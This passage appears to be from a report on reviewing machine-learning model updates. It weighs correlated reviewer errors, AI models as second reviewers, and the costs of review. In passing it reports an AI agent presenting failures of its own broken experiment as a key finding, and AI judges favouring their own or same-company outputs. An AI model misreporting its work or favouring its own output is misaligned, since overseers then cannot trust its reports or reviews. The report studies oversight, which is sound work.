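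An organisation can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' misses by planting faults. If both reviewers check the same 100 faults and each misses 20, about 4 would get past both if their misses were independent. If 12 do, the correlation is about 0.5, and the organisation should look for a second reviewer with a different background.

### Can an AI model be the second reviewer?

An AI reviewer costs little and is available at any hour. The breast-screening trials show that AI review can work when developers train a system for one task and researchers test it against confirmed diagnoses. The evidence is much weaker for a general-purpose language model that reads an evidence file and gives an opinion.

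Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten language models judge whether finished code was correct. Each model reviewed 2,180 items, half correct and half containing a mistake that the AI agent that wrote the code had missed. On average the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the faulty code, while the strict ones caught more of it but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

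The test was harder than reviewing ordinary code because every faulty item had already got past its author. It was therefore a fair test of a second reviewer, whose job is to find what the first check missed. The ten models were recent and included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so their age does not explain the result.

#### Models that share their mistakes

A reviewing model from another company can still make the same errors as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

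Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, so it is not the ρ in the formula above. This agreement is also a problem for review, because a model that grades another's work by comparing it with its own answer will approve any mistake they share. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

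Newer work supports this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a more specialised kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. A larger panel of models is therefore a poor remedy. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), extra judges help less than you would expect from their number.

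A second review by a different model can still catch more errors than a second review by the original one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that produced the work and one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. A small, cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

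#### Do models prefer their own work?

Companies increasingly use AI to write both the code and the report about it, and an AI reviewer may favor its own work. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a hiring experiment in which language models preferred résumés they had written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The bias against résumés written by people ranged from 68% to 88% across the major models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that such a preference can extend to other models in the same family. The cause is uncertain, and the preference may simply be for a familiar style. Whatever the cause, if the lender's engineers used a language model to write the evidence file, the same model would be a poor choice to review it.

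The research group Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, so even the best models' work still needs checking.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake that a reviewer of model updates has to catch. It ran a small experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who made that mistake could reject a sound update because of a broken test, or approve a harmful one.

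New evidence seems to help more than another opinion. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 51% of the chains on their own. They completed 59% when the researchers used hidden tests to tell them that a request had failed, but not what was wrong, and gave them one chance to repair it. For the lender, this suggests using AI to write and run extra tests on the frozen candidate, and leaving the decision to a person who can check the results.

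An AI reviewer can itself drift. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system caught more cancers than the first human reader on past images. When researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed resetting. If a company relies on an AI reviewer, someone must therefore review that model's updates too.

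### What a review has to save

Suppose 2% of a company's updates are harmful, each harmful update costs $500,000, and review stops 70% of them. Review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × $500,000 = $7,000 per update. If each review takes $2,000 of staff time and the delay loses $3,000 of the update's benefit, review costs $5,000 per update. The company gains an average of $2,000 per update, or $200,000 over 100 updates, even though about 98 of those updates are harmless.

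The calculation also has to include sound updates that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Let *h* be the share of updates that are harmful, *c* the share of those that review catches and *L* the loss from each. Let *r* be the share of sound updates it refuses and *W* the cost of each wrong refusal, including rework and lost benefit. With *S* for staff time and *D* for delay, the net gain per update is

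*hcL* − *S* − *D* − (1 − *h*)*rW*.

Each row below changes one figure in the original example, which had no wrong refusals.

| Change | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Net result per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 gain |
| Only 1% of updates are harmful | $3,500 | $5,000 | $1,500 loss |
| Review catches only 40% of them | $4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 loss |
| A harmful update costs $300,000 | $4,200 | $5,000 | $800 loss |
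| Delay costs $6,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 loss |
| 5% of sound updates refused, at $20,000 each | $7,000 | $5,980 | $1,020 gain |
| 15% of sound updates refused, at $20,000 each | $7,000 | $7,940 | $940 loss |

The original gain from review disappears if fewer than about 1.4% of updates are harmful, or if review catches fewer than half of the harmful ones. Few companies know either rate that precisely, and the code-review experiment above makes a catch rate of one half quite plausible.

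Wrong refusals matter because sound updates are much more common than harmful ones. A reviewer as strict as those in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, who refused 41% of sound updates, would cost the company about $8,000 per update in wrong refusals alone, more than the $7,000 the review saves. The cost falls sharply if a refusal only sends the engineer back for a quick check. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly told agents that one in ten correct submissions had failed, the share of projects the agents completed fell by at most two percentage points.

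Adding a second reviewer is harder to justify than appointing the first. Suppose 2% of updates are harmful, each harmful update costs $500,000, and the first reviewer catches 80% of them. An equally good second reviewer whose misses correlate with the first's at 0.5 would catch a further 8% of harmful updates, saving an average of 0.02 × 0.08 × $500,000 = $800 per update reviewed. A fully independent one would catch a further 16%, saving $1,600. Neither saving covers the $2,000 of staff time, even if the two reviewers work at the same time and cause no extra delay. The correlated reviewer becomes worthwhile only when a harmful update costs more than $1.25 million, and the independent one when it costs more than $625,000.

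#### Losses that the average leaves out

The $500,000 figure may leave out rare disasters. Knight Capital lost over $460 million from one bad installation. If only one update in 100,000 did that much damage, the expected loss would be $4,600 per update, and a review that stopped 70% of such accidents would save another $3,220 per update on average. A company can hardly estimate such a small probability from its own records, but ignoring it means treating it as zero.

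A mistake can also spoil later work. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, a request that built on broken code failed about twice as often as one that built on sound code, and the agents seldom repaired the original fault. If other systems depend on an update, the loss from a fault missed before release includes the damage to those systems.

Some of the loss from a faulty model falls on people other than the lender. If the model refuses 200 sound applicants, the lender loses the profit on 200 loans. The applicants may lose a car, a flat or a job they could not reach without the car, and none of that appears in the lender's accounts. Review could therefore lose the lender money even when it would benefit customers by more than it costs. This is the best argument for a legal duty to review, and it is strongest where the people harmed cannot easily tell what happened or take their business elsewhere.

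### Urgent fixes, quick approvals and too many changes

Delaying an update for review can do harm when the update repairs a security flaw. Suppose a flaw in the lender's application system exposes customers' records, with an expected loss of $5,000 a day. A three-day review would cost $15,000, more than twice what review saves on the average update in the example. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. If a reviewer can check a small fix within an hour, the lender avoids most of the loss from delay. Engineers are also more likely to make mistakes under pressure, so a short check is probably worth more than usual. When even an hour is too long, the lender can use its emergency procedure.

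Another objection is that people will approve whatever they receive. Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 code changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI alone reviewed another 23%. People helped review the remaining 16%, and more than a quarter of their comments were instructions to AI agents.

These were open-source projects, and most presumably had no duty to review anything. The problem is also older than AI agents. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the former and 31% of the latter. These figures show that people don't always use a review function when a platform has one, which is a reason to use software that blocks unreviewed releases.

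Software that blocks a release cannot make a reviewer pay attention. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 people who work with software and found that most initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but reported largely the same checks for both. The lender could test its reviewer in the same way as its loan officers, by occasionally submitting candidate updates with planted faults along with some known to be sound.

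The hardest objection to answer is that AI now produces changes faster than people can read them, and each may take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If the $2,000 in the cost example buys 20 hours of an expert's time, a full-time reviewer could handle about 85 updates a year, and a lender that wanted to review every nightly version would need more than four reviewers.

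Companies could combine many changes into one review, but DORA's evidence on large batches suggests they should not combine too many. Sorting updates by risk is better, and the cost formula can help set the threshold for full review. If 4% of updates that use a new data source are harmful, reviewing one saves $14,000, which is more than the review's $5,000 cost. If only 0.5% of routine retraining runs are harmful, reviewing one saves $1,750, so the lender would do better to rely on automated tests. These percentages are guesses until somebody checks them, so the lender should also send a random sample of its routine updates for full review and adjust the threshold if the reviewer finds more faults than expected.
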